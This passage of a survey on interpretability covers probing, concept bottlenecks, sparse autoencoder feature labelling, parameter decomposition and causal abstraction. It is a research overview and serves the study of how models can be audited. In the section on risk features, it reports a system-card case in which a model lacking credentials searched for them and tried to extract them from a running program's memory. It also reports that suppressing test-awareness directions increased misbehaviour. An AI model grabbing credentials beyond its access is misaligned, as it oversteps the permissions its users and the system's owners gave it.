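A more direct test is to remove the concept and see whether the model gets worse at its task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with grammatical properties in BERT. They trained a linear probe, deleted the directions it relied on, and repeated this on what remained until no linear probe did much better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT predicted words and compared the result with the effect of deleting the same number of random directions.

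| Property | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before | After removing property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Part of speech (12 types)** | 31.8% | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| **Named entities** | 86.1% | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| **Start of a phrase** | 59.3% | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| **Grammatical relation** | 11.4% | 76.0% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

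The probe for phrase starts was 26 points more accurate than always guessing the most common label, yet removing that information did not hurt BERT's performance. The probe for named entities beat the same baseline by only 7 points, but removing named-entity information lowered BERT's accuracy by 11 points. The result for grammatical relations is harder to interpret because the procedure deleted 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and deleting 738 random dimensions was nearly as harmful.

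In these runs, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, compared with 0.25 for removing random directions, so BERT may use phrase boundaries slightly. They also suggest that an earlier layer may already have used the information. A later section covers interchange interventions, which replace the information instead of deleting it.

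In *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical reason why a probe cannot show that a network uses the information the probe detects. They prove that a network built from ReLUs, a common kind of unit, can treat two sets of inputs as distinct features only if the sets are linearly separable at some layer. But separability isn't sufficient, because later layers can map both sets to the same output.

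For example, suppose one number h in an activation is 2 for harmless requests and 5 for harmful ones. A probe with a threshold of 3.5 separates them. If the next layer computes max(0, h − 10), it returns 0 for both, and the difference is lost to later layers. In a transformer, the residual stream would carry h past that layer, so the difference would go unused only if no later layer used it either.

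Walker and colleagues propose training probes on *centroids* instead of activations. To calculate a centroid, they take the Jacobian of the part of the network under study and add up its rows. Each entry in the result is the total rate at which the outputs change with one number in the activation. In the example, small changes to 2 or 5 have no effect on the outputs, so both centroids are zero and a probe can't separate them.

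One experiment tested the idea on a network trained to classify pictures of clothing. The experimenters coloured the pictures in ten colours and varied how closely colour matched the type of clothing. A probe on activations could read the colour even when it was random and so useless for the task, whereas a probe on centroids could read it only to the extent that it was relevant to the task.

But centroids can miss information that a model uses. In the earlier two-output model, the logits are 2h₁ and 0, so the Jacobian and the centroid are the same for every input, even though h₁ alone determines the output. A centroid describes how the network would respond to small changes in the activation, and two states can share that response while producing different outputs.

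### Forcing the decision through concepts

Another way to make sure a model uses human concepts is to build it to decide from those concepts alone. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) split a model into two parts. The first, g, predicts a list of labelled concepts from the input x, and the second, f, makes the final decision using only that list, so the output is f(g(x)). For knee X-rays, the ten concepts included bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint space, and the output was a grade for the severity of arthritis. If a radiologist sees that the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur, she can correct that value and get a new grade.

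Koh and colleagues trained the two parts in three ways. In the independent version, they trained f on the true concept labels, and in the sequential version, they trained it on g's predictions. In the joint version, they trained both parts together to minimise the task error plus λ times the concept error. They compared all three versions with a standard network on the X-rays and on photographs of 200 bird species, for which they used 112 concepts such as wing colour. To get concept errors for the standard network, they trained linear probes on its activations.

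| Model | X-ray grade error | X-ray concept error | Bird species error | Bird concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent** | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| **Sequential** | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| **Joint** | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| **Standard** | 0.441 | 0.680 (probe) | 17.5% | 9.3% (probe) |

The X-ray figures are root mean square errors. On X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. On birds, the standard network identified species most accurately of the four, but its concepts were the hardest to read. A researcher who probes a standard network after training may find that it never learned the concepts cleanly.

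The original bird annotations were noisy, so Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same attributes. If most crows in the data had black wings, they labelled all crows as having black wings, whatever each photo showed.

A bottleneck guarantees that the decision passes through a set of numbers named after human concepts, but those numbers can also carry information that their names don't suggest. This is called concept leakage. Suppose a model has to tell cats from dogs using only "has fur" and "has a tail". Both animals have both, so the task should be impossible. But if the model gives "has fur" a value of 0.91 for cats and 0.97 for dogs, f can use the difference to identify the species. Both values round to "yes", so a check of concept accuracy would not detect the leakage.

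Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, describe earlier experiments in which researchers trained a model to report the shape and size of a white figure that was always in the centre of the image. They then moved the figure and tried to predict, from the shape and size values alone, whether it was nearer the top-right or the bottom-left corner. The predictions were better than chance, so the values must have carried information about position.

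Marconato and colleagues define the amount of leakage as

Λ = (best average log-likelihood using the concepts) − (best average log-likelihood without them),

for a label that the concepts should not help to predict. If the two corners are equally common, the best guess without the concepts has an average log-likelihood of −1 bit. If the concepts allowed a well-calibrated predictor to be 75 per cent sure and right 75 per cent of the time, the average would rise to −0.81, and the leakage would be 0.19 bits.

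Joint training allows leakage because training on the task can change the concepts the model learns. On the bird dataset, Koh and colleagues set λ to 0.01, which gave the concept labels little weight, and the joint model's species error was about four percentage points lower than the independent model's. Leakage is one possible reason for this gain.

### The case for a shared vocabulary

The strongest justification for fitting human concepts onto a network is that people can only check what they can name. A bank can't show that its model ignores an applicant's ethnicity unless someone can say which part of the model's reasoning would count as using it. A developer's policy on harmful requests is written in ordinary words, so an investigator comparing a model with the policy has to describe the model in those words at some point.

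Highlighting the part of an input that mattered doesn't show which concept the model responded to. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a model that labels a picture of a red sports car "positive". A heat map can highlight the pixels that mattered, but those pixels are the same whether the model responded to "car", "red" or "sporty", so a viewer can't tell how the model would treat a red bicycle.

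They define interpretability as the ability of a machine to communicate with a particular person. The person matters because "intraepithelial" may be essential in an explanation for a doctor but useless to a patient. Communication requires concepts with the same name to have roughly the same meaning on both sides, and Marconato and colleagues turn this into a test. Imagine that a person has a knob for each of her own concepts, such as colour and shape, and can watch the machine's values as she turns them. She can transfer her names to those values if two conditions hold:

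- Each machine value responds to only one of her concepts. A value that mixed colour and shape would match neither name.
- On average, the value moves steadily in one direction as she turns the knob. If it jumped around, she could not predict what a change would do.

The machine can use different units from hers. One value may track temperature in Celsius and another in Fahrenheit, and she could call both "temperature". A second version of the definition also lets related values, such as the coordinates of an object, share a name as a group. Marconato and colleagues prove that there is no leakage between the concepts when the conditions hold.

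Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, include a shared vocabulary in their definition of an interpretable model. They consider a user's ability to predict the model's outputs necessary but not sufficient. No one could check these predictions for every raw input, since even a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible values, or about 10³⁰. If ten yes-or-no concepts contain everything relevant to the decision, there are only 1,024 cases to check.

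The user then needs a translation between the model's concepts and her own, and it must preserve which objects each concept covers. Translating "black" into French as "noir" works because both words apply to the same objects, but translating it as "un" does not. Finally, the user must be able to follow the rule that leads from concepts to a decision. A student who reasons only in weighted sums could not follow an XOR rule even if she understood both of its inputs. Barbiero and colleagues conclude that a decision tree over individual pixels is not interpretable, however simple its rules, because pixels are not concepts that people reason with.

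Some critics argue that interpretability cannot have a universal definition because it depends on the user and the task. Barbiero and colleagues agree that it does, so their definition refers to a specific user's concepts and ways of reasoning.

Both papers set out what a description must be like for a person to use it, but this doesn't establish that a given network can be described that way. Marconato and colleagues explicitly distinguish interpretability from faithfulness. They point out that someone may use "redness" to judge whether an apple is ripe, although redness does not cause the ripening. Similarly, a human concept could correlate with a model's decisions without playing any part in them. The model may also rely on distinctions that people have no word for yet, as discussed in a later section.

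### Comparing confusions with a human hierarchy

Human knowledge includes relations between concepts, such as that an oak is a tree and a tree is a plant. In *Abstraction Alignment*, Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models follow such relations by examining which concepts they confuse. They take a hierarchy that people have already agreed on, place the model's output probabilities at the bottom, and add them up level by level. They then measure how much the uncertainty, calculated as entropy, falls from one level to the next.

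Suppose an image classifier gives three labels probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, for an entropy of 1.37 bits. If all three are kinds of tree, grouping them gives "tree" a probability of 1 and reduces the entropy to zero, because the only uncertainty was about the species. If the labels belong to three unrelated groups, the entropy stays at 1.37 bits.

Boggust and colleagues applied this to a classifier that was 67.7 per cent accurate on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes and 20 broader groups. The model was confident in one class, or at least in one group, for nearly half of the images, but these accounted for only 18 per cent of its mistakes. Half of its mistakes came from images where it spread its probability over at least four separate concepts. The human grouping worked well for some classes. For example, moving from "baby", "boy", "girl", "man" and "woman" to the group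 "people" removed 74 per cent of the uncertainty.

A mismatch between a model and a concept hierarchy may come from a flaw in the hierarchy. The classifier confused sharks with whales and dolphins, which the hierarchy puts in a different group because sharks are fish. These animals look alike in a tiny picture, so grouping them by appearance would have matched the model better. The hierarchy also splits vehicles into two arbitrary groups because its designers wanted exactly five classes in each.

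The choice of human categories can also change the results of evaluating a language model. One benchmark tests whether a model ranks one specific answer, such as "Alberta", above one general answer, such as "Canada". BERT-large ranked the specific answer higher for 42 per cent of locations. When Boggust and colleagues compared all the related specific answers in a large lexical database with all the more general ones, the figure rose to 97 per cent. Part of that rise may be due to the scoring, which uses the most probable answer on each side and so favours the side with more candidates. For GPT-2, the figure fell from 48 to 45 per cent.

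The method uses outputs as a stand-in for internal states. When a model is confident and correct, there is no confusion to analyse, so the method reveals little about it.

The method can also be applied to human labels. Boggust and colleagues used it with four experts in clinical coding, the job of assigning standard disease and procedure codes to patient records. The experts compared the codes attached to 3,372 hospital notes, in a dataset that developers use to train automatic coders, with ICD-9, an older World Health Organization classification. They found few codes for pregnancy and childbirth, and worried that "unspecified" codes appeared too often. A model could reproduce those vague codes and still score well against the dataset. ICD-9 itself was partly at fault, and the organisation made the codes more specific in the next edition.

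## Do sparse features track concepts or effects on output?

A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions from a model's activations alone, without the labelled concepts that a probe needs. Researchers treat each direction, or feature, as a candidate unit of the model's computation. But training uses neither human concepts nor the model's outputs, so a feature is not guaranteed to track either.

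### What the training rewards

Networks seem to represent more features than they have neurons, which researchers call superposition. A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this by rewriting each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list, or dictionary. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, give the standard form. For an activation a, the encoder and decoder compute

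f = ReLU(Wa + b) and â = Dᵀf + c.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so most entries of f can be zero. Each nonzero entry is the strength of one feature. The decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction, a row of D, and adds the results to get â, an approximation of a. In the experiments on GPT-2 Small, the dictionary started with 46,080 features, 60 times the number of entries in an activation.

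Training minimises

L = ‖a − â‖² + φ Σ fᵢ.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty on the total strength of the features, weighted by φ. Some autoencoders penalise the number of active features instead, as in the JumpReLU version that *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes.

Suppose a = (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild a exactly from the first two directions with strengths 3 and 4, or from the third alone with strength 5. The penalty is 7φ in the first case and 5φ in the second, so training favours the single feature.

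The loss doesn't depend on what a direction does later in the network. In the earlier two-output model, h₁ determined the output and h₂ had no effect. Suppose h₁ is always 0 or 0.2, h₂ is always 0 or 5, and the dictionary has room for only one feature. Leaving out h₂ gives a squared error of up to 25, while leaving out h₁ gives at most 0.04, so training would keep h₂ even though it doesn't affect the output.

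Zaher and colleagues criticise the loss on these grounds. They don't test the point themselves, but they cite a finding that replacing a layer's activation with its reconstruction can raise a model's loss several times as much as a random change of the same size. But Braun and colleagues cite earlier work in which moving activations along learned features changed the output more than moving them along other directions, such as principal components. So many features do affect the output, even though the loss doesn't require it.

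### Where the labels come from

Human concepts enter after training. With tens of thousands of features in a dictionary, researchers usually leave the labelling to a language model, in three steps:

1. Run the network on a large body of text and record where each feature is active.
2. Show another model some of the passages that activate a feature most strongly, and ask it to describe what they have in common.
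3. Ask a model to predict the feature's activations on new text from that description, and score the description by how well the predictions match.

Every step looks at inputs. A feature could have no effect on the output and still get a perfect score.

The labels also depend on the choice of text, prompt and labelling model, as *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) points out. The word on which a feature fires may not be the word that caused it to fire, and a labelling model that sees only activations may give a vague label like "variety of words on variety of topics". The paper proposes deriving some labels from the weights instead, by finding tokens with unusually strong connections to a feature and keeping only those that activate it in an actual run. For features that respond to particular tokens whatever the context, these labels matched or beat the usual ones.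 Most context-dependent features need a different method, which traces the earlier tokens that contributed to each activation and hides the rest from the labelling model.

### Two ends of a feature

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) gives an example of what an input-based label can miss. One feature is active mainly on sentences about business and finance, but amplifying it makes the model more likely to write about war. Together, these facts suggest that the feature relates to phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

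VocabProj and TokenChange are two methods for describing a feature by its effects on the model's output. VocabProj multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that produces the logits and lists the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. This takes a single multiplication, but it skips the layers between the feature and the output, and it works less well for features in early layers. TokenChange amplifies the feature while the model reads 32 random prompts, then lists the tokens whose logits changed most on average. A language model then turns each method's list into a description.

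Gur-Arieh and colleagues then tested each description in two ways. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the description passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. For the output test, they generated 12 passages with the feature amplified and 12 with each of two random features amplified. A judge model read the description and tried to pick the matching set, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

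Descriptions based on activating inputs did better on the input test, and those based on outputs did better on the output test, with gaps of up to 15 to 30 percentage points. Descriptions that combined both kinds of evidence did best on both tests. The highest output scores were only about 66 per cent for features of the residual stream and 45 to 50 per cent for features inside layers, so many descriptions failed to identify what their feature did. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that the output test is noisy, and that a method built on vocabulary tokens may struggle with features that are hard to put into words, such as a token's position.

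They also compared descriptions by hand for 100 features, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. The input and output descriptions were similar for 41 features. For 23, the output description was a more general version of the input one, and for another 23 the two covered different aspects that made sense together. The remaining 13 had no clear relation.

A feature's effect on output can also help to find inputs that activate it. Researchers call a feature dead if nothing in their text activates it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 dead features from Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, and built prompts from the tokens that each feature promoted or suppressed. These prompts activated 62 per cent of the dead features in the residual stream and 9 per cent of those inside layers. In most successful cases, the prompt was just the start-of-text marker followed by one token.

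### Linking the two descriptions

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, built an agent that writes three hypotheses about each feature: what activates it, what it promotes, and how the two are connected. For example, a feature that is active on "cat" and "kitten" might promote "cute" and "lovely", and the third hypothesis would be that mentions of cats prompt affectionate language. The agent chooses experiments, checks its scores and revises whichever hypothesis failed, for up to ten rounds.

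The input score is stricter than the one above. A language model writes prompts that should activate the feature and near misses that should not. The score is the harmonic mean of the success rates on the two sets, so if 90 per cent of the first set activate the feature but only 60 per cent of the near misses leave it inactive, the score is 72 per cent. Passing requires at least 80 per cent on each set.

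The output score measures how well the description matches the changes in logits when the agent amplifies the feature. Suppose the logits of "cute", "lovely" and "whilst" rise by 3, 2 and 1, while that of "fierce" falls by 1.5. The description "affectionate words" covers 5 of the 6 points of increase and scores 0.83. "Words for an animal's temperament" also covers "fierce", which the feature suppresses, so its score drops by 1.5/6 to 0.58. The pass mark is 0.5. A judge model rates the link from 1 to 5, and a pass requires at least a 4.

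The agent's average input score on 100 features from Gemma 2 2B was 91.4 per cent, compared with 78.3 for an earlier agent that describes only inputs. Its output score was 66.7 per cent, compared with 27.8 for TokenChange. The second comparison is uneven because the agent could use the score to keep revising its answer and used about 157 times as many tokens. To check the judge, two researchers rated the links for 40 features without seeing the judge's scores. They agreed with its pass-or-fail decisions in 95.0 and 92.5 per cent of cases.

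Of the 250 features, 215 had input and output descriptions that both passed. Liu and colleagues then sorted these 215 by how the two descriptions were related.

| Relation | Share | Active on | Promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Same concept** | 29.3% | Construction materials | "mortar", "limestone" |
| **Different but linked** | 63.7% | Tourism | "Malibu", "Kauai" |
| **No established link** | 7.0% | "Progress" and related forms | "whilst", "enquiry" |

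For 70.7 per cent of these features, the input label would therefore be the wrong name for the output effect. The figure depends on how finely one divides concepts. For example, one feature is active on trucks and promotes "freight" and "loading". Liu and colleagues put it in the middle group, but someone with a broad concept of road transport might put it in the first.

The result is also a problem for a common standard of interpretability. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) adopt the working hypothesis that an interpretable feature must activate reliably in response to a human concept, and that changing the feature must change the same concept in the output. A feature that responds to mentions of tourism by promoting the names of destinations fails this standard, although it is easy to understand.

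### Coffee, coffins and climate change

Ronge and colleagues tested whether Anthropic's published results on interpretable features hold in an open model. They used Llama 3.1 8B, public autoencoders with about 32,000 features per layer, and labels written by a language model.

The basic results carried over. A layer 18 feature labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. Amplifying the feature changed the model's continuation of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee.

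Other labels failed, such as "references to coffee" for a feature in layer 29. The feature was active on the word "coffin" because it responded to the token "coff". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it, the model finished a sentence about a funeral with words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". The feature's inputs and effects match, and only the human label is wrong. Liu and colleagues' near misses might not reveal the mistake, because they are close in meaning, as tea is to coffee, while "coffin" is close only in spelling. But their agent can also try every token in the vocabulary, which should reveal it.

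A feature labelled as references to climate change was active on more than 96 per cent of tokens. Another, labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", was active on "cup of poison" but not on "coffee" by itself.

Layer 18 had five features with labels about coffee. Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms to suit each label, such as "WiFi" for café culture, and compared the features' rescaled activations. Only two of the five features responded to their own terms more strongly than the other four did. The feature labelled as coffee's "cultural significance" responded to its own terms only about a quarter as strongly as the general coffee feature did, so someone trying to suppress that topic would have little reason to trust the label.

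These cases were hand-picked, so they show that such failures exist but not how common they are. Better labelling would fix some of them, but it could not fix the dependence on steering strength. In one test, slightly amplifying a feature labelled "mentions of tennis" changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and tennis appeared only at twice that strength.

### Turning a risk feature down and up

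A case from a much larger model shows how complicated a feature's effect can be. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) describes a session in which a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The model lacked the credentials to sign it and said so. When the user replied "But you did it before!", the model searched for credentials and eventually tried to extract them from a running program's memory.

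Features labelled as security risks and as unsafe or risky code were active during the search. Anthropic found that turning the "unsafe and risky code" feature either down or up reduced the search. If the feature caused the search, turning it up should have increased it. With the feature turned down, the model worked on the task by ordinary means and didn't consider reading the program's memory. It often stopped when the feature was turned up, describing the task as unsafe and refusing to continue.

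For this feature, the card reports the opposite of the summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, which said that blocking the risk features made the model more aggressive. In a separate experiment, Anthropic modestly increased misbehaviour by suppressing internal directions that represent the model's awareness of being tested. Anthropic had built these directions by contrasting pairs of prompts, rather than taking features from an autoencoder.

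In some other settings, moderately turning up a feature for a forbidden action made the action more common, but turning it up further led to refusals. Anthropic suggests that such features carry both the idea of the action and a negative association, so a weak signal may prompt the model to consider the action, while a strong one triggers refusal. In support, the card reports that the ten emotion directions most similar to the "unsafe and risky code" feature were all negative, though the highest cosine similarity was only 0.13. The experiments used early versions of the model, and the effects of individual features often changed during training.

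A label such as "promotes refusal" would therefore be true of this feature only at some strengths and in some contexts. The output tests above are limited in the same way, since each amplifies a feature over a chosen range and on chosen prompts. A measure that recorded only whether the model searched for credentials would also group the two interventions together, although one led to ordinary work and the other to a refusal.

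### Training on the output

Instead of measuring effects afterwards, researchers can put the output into the loss. Braun and colleagues replaced the activation with its reconstruction, ran the rest of the network and compared the new output distribution ŷ with the original y. Their end-to-end autoencoder minimises

L = KL(ŷ, y) + φ Σ fᵢ.

The error in rebuilding the activation no longer counts. In the two-output example, this loss would keep h₁ and drop h₂.

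The reconstruction may produce the right output through different computations in later layers than the original activation would. Braun and colleagues therefore trained a third kind of autoencoder, which must also reproduce the activations in later layers. The table compares three autoencoders from the middle of GPT-2 Small. The last column shows how much the model's prediction loss rises from its normal value of 3.139 when the reconstruction replaces the activation.

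| What the autoencoder must preserve | Features active at once | Features in use | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The activation** | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| **The output** | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| **The output and later activations** | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The output-trained autoencoder used fewer than half as many active features as the standard one, with about the same damage to the model's predictions. Much of what the standard autoencoder represents must therefore matter little for the model's predictions on ordinary text.

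Output training took 2 to 3.5 times as long. The version trained only on outputs also reproduced later activations far less accurately, so it probably reached the same predictions through different computations. A third version, which added the later activations to the loss, largely fixed this. Its features were at least as easy to label as standard ones, but the labels and scores were based on the inputs that activated the features, so the comparison does not show whether their effects were easier to predict.

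Braun and colleagues found a direction with little effect on the output that the standard autoencoder represented faithfully and the third version did not. Omitting such a direction improves a short account of ordinary behaviour. But an autoencoder trained on outputs is not penalized for dropping a direction that matters only in a rare situation absent from the training text, so an auditor could also miss that direction.

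### Taking apart the weights

An autoencoder describes a network's activations, but the weights do the computing. Parameter decomposition splits the weights into parts. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) applies one version to small models, including toy models with known mechanisms. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applies a newer version to a small but complete language model.

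It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ Σ uᵢvᵢᵀ.

Given an activation x, piece i computes the number vᵢ·x and adds that multiple of uᵢ to the result. If vᵢ·x is zero, removing the piece doesn't change the result for that input. The pieces are trained to add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed for any one input.

Removing any combination of the pieces that an input does not need must also leave the output unchanged. If the method produced two pieces that cancel exactly, such as uvᵀ and −uvᵀ, removing both would leave the output unchanged, but removing only one would change it. A test that always removed them together would miss this problem. The 2025 method removed random combinations, while the newer one searches for the combinations whose removal changes the output most and trains the pieces to reduce that change.

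Bushnaq and colleagues tested the newer method on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and compared it with transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but imitate what a layer computes. The decomposition achieved a better balance between sparsity and accuracy under standard training objectives, and its pieces were about as easy to interpret. Some computations were spread across several attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. One pair of pieces detected "it" followed by a verb such as "is". The researchers also edited by hand the part of the model involved in predicting emotions.

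The main gain is the ability to make that kind of edit, because researchers can see what to change from a description in terms of weights. The main limit so far is scale, since Llama 3.1 8B has about 120 times as many parameters as the model studied. Training ties the pieces to the model's outputs but doesn't label them, so people or language models still have to, with the same risk of getting a label wrong.

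### Are features the model's own units?

It is doubtful that a model has a fixed set of features, though researchers often speak of finding "the features." Ronge and colleagues recount a result from Anthropic in which an autoencoder with 1 million features had one feature for San Francisco, one with 4 million had two, and one with 34 million had eleven. Researchers call this *feature splitting*.

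Feature splitting happens because it lowers the training loss. Suppose text about San Francisco's bridges gives the activation (1, 0.3) and text about its hotels gives (1, −0.3). A single feature along (1, 0) leaves an error of 0.09 in both cases. Two features, one along each activation, leave no error, and still only one is active at a time. A dictionary with spare features will therefore split the feature, whether or not the model treats the two topics differently. Braun and colleagues point out that a large enough dictionary could have a separate feature for every piece of data. In their experiments, features trained on outputs were less tightly clustered than standard ones, which suggests less splitting.

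The sparsity penalty can also cause *feature absorption*, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one. Suppose a network represents "harmful request" as (1, 0) and "about explosives" as (0, 1), and every request about explosives is harmful. Such a request gives the activation (1, 1). With a separate feature for each concept, the penalty is 2φ, while a merged feature pointing along (1, 1) rebuilds the same activation with a strength of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41φ. Training then favours the merged feature, and the "harmful request" feature stays inactive on requests about explosives. Its label would still look right, because every input that activates it is harmful, but an auditor who relied on it would miss requests about explosives. A linear probe could still read the general concept from the network's own activation.

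Parameter decomposition should resist splitting because any combination of the pieces that an input does not need must be removable without changing the output. Suppose eleven near-copies of a piece each made the full contribution for San Francisco. An input would need only one, so the output would have to stay the same whether the other ten were removed or kept. But keeping them would make the contribution about eleven times as large as it should be, so training rules out such copies. Bushnaq and colleagues did find less splitting than with transcoders.

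Another check is to repeat the training from a different random start. Braun and colleagues found that two standard autoencoders learned similar features, as did two trained on both outputs and later activations, but two trained on outputs alone learned quite different ones. So preserving the output does not determine a single set of units, even within one model. The agreement between standard autoencoders is encouraging, but it comes from GPT-2 Small, and Astral Codex Ten describes different teams getting different results when they mapped the same model. Even consistent agreement would not settle the question, because both runs may learn a pattern in the text that the network never uses.

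## Does causal abstraction join the two approaches?

Causal abstraction seems to join the two approaches. Researchers write down a simple algorithm with readable variables and propose where the network stores each one, then intervene on the network to see whether its outputs change as the algorithm predicts. The variables come from human concepts, as in a concept-defined abstraction, but researchers judge their fit by the model's outputs, as in an output-defined one. Sparse features, by contrast, are named after they are found, and the name may describe something the network never uses.

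### Two pairs of shapes

Geiger and colleagues demonstrate the method on the hierarchical equality task. The input is four items in two pairs, and the correct answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. "Circle, circle, square, square" gets a yes, as does "circle, square, square, circle", but "circle, circle, circle, square" gets a no. An obvious algorithm has three steps:

1. Y₁: are the first two items equal?
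2. Y₂: are the last two items equal?
3. Z: do Y₁ and Y₂ have the same answer?

Comparing outputs without intervening can't show whether a network computes Y₁ and Y₂, because the network could reach the right answers another way, such as by memorising them.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, set the weights of a tiny network by hand so that it follows this algorithm. Write a circle as 0 and a square as 1. The first hidden layer turns the items x₁ to x₄ into four numbers:

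h = (max(0, x₁ − x₂), max(0, x₂ − x₁), max(0, x₃ − x₄), max(0, x₄ − x₃)).

If the first pair matches, h₁ and h₂ are both 0. If not, one of them is 1. The numbers h₃ and h₄ do the same for the second pair. With a = h₁ + h₂ and b = h₃ + h₄, the remaining layers compute

y = max(0, |a − b| − 0.99(a + b)),

and the network answers "yes" when y is 0. If both pairs match, a and b are 0, and so is y. If neither matches, the second term in the brackets is −1.98, so y is again 0. If only one pair matches, y is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 and the answer is "no".

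### One interchange intervention

Suppose a researcher proposes that h₃ and h₄ together store Y₂. She can test this with an interchange intervention. She runs the network on a *base* input and a *source* input, copies the values of h₃ and h₄ from the source run into the base run, and lets the base run finish.

| Run | Items | h | Y₁ | Y₂ | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Base** | Circle, circle, circle, square | (0, 0, 0, 1) | Yes | No | No |
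| **Source** | Square, circle, square, square | (1, 0, 0, 0) | No | Yes | No |
| **Base with h₃ and h₄ from source** | – | (0, 0, 0, 0) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

She makes the matching change to the algorithm by keeping Y₁ from the base and taking Y₂ from the source. Both values are "yes", so the algorithm also answers "yes". Both original runs ended in "no", so the new answer can't be a copy of either. Unlike the deletion experiments on BERT, this intervention replaces information with a value that a real input produced.

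*Interchange-intervention accuracy* is the share of such interventions after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. If the base and source are always the same input, it is the share of inputs on which the network and the algorithm agree. Geiger and colleagues' own hand-built network is larger and handles three shapes, giving 3⁴ = 81 inputs. There are 81² = 6,561 ways to choose a base and a source for one variable, and 81³ = 531,441 ways to choose a base and a separate source for each of the two variables. The network matches the algorithm every time, so its accuracy is 100 per cent.

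The general requirement is similar to the earlier one for abstracting a program. Intervening on the network and then translating its state into the algorithm's variables must give the same result as translating first and then making the corresponding intervention on the algorithm.

### Finding the variable in a trained network

In a trained network, nobody knows in advance where Y₂ is, and training tends to spread a variable over many neurons that also carry other information. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe earlier work on a network trained on hierarchical equality. The researchers could not match Y₁ and Y₂ to any groups of neurons, but succeeded after rotating the hidden layer's coordinates.

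*Distributed alignment search* finds such a rotation automatically:

1. The researcher chooses a layer, a variable and the number of dimensions, k, that the variable may occupy.
2. The program rotates the base and source activations, copies k coordinates from the source to the base, and rotates the result back.
3. The network finishes the run, and the program compares its output with the algorithm's answer.
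4. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to make the algorithm's answer more probable. The network's own weights stay fixed.
5. After many rounds, the researcher measures interchange-intervention accuracy on new pairs of inputs.

Suppose an activation has two numbers and the search has found the direction u = (0.6, 0.8). The base activation (−1, 2) has a coordinate of 1 along u, and the source activation (1, 3) has a coordinate of 3. The intervention raises the base's coordinate to 3 without changing the perpendicular part. Setting this one variable changes both numbers in the activation, which becomes (−1, 2) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.2, 3.6).

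A probe is trained to read a label correctly, whereas distributed alignment search trains a rotation to produce the right output after a swap. Getting that output doesn't guarantee that the network uses the information, because the search optimizes for any swap that makes the algorithm fit and may find one that works for the wrong reason.

### A map that does the work

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the map from activations to variables to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, considered what happens if the map can be any reversible function. They proved that every algorithm for a task then fits every network that meets five assumptions:

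- The set of possible inputs is countable, as the set of finite strings is.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
- The network has room for the algorithm, so that groups of its neurons can be put in the same order as the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues argue that real language models come close to meeting the second and third assumptions, and that a large network can easily meet the fourth.

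A small circuit that Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss shows how a complex map can create a match. One of its two internal values, d₁, records whether the items in the first pair are the same. The other, d₂, already holds the final answer, which the output copies. Nothing in the circuit uses d₁, and no value records whether the items in the last pair are the same.

A researcher can still define Y₁ as d₁ and Y₂ as "d₁ and d₂ agree". This gives the right values, because if the first pair matches and the final answer is yes, the last pair must match too. In the base run above, d₁ is yes and d₂ is no, so Y₂ is no. In the source run, both are no, so Y₂ is yes. Copying Y₂ from the source run into the base run makes Y₁ and Y₂ both yes. Converting these back into the circuit's own values leaves d₁ at yes and changes d₂ to yes, so the output becomes "yes", as the algorithm predicts.

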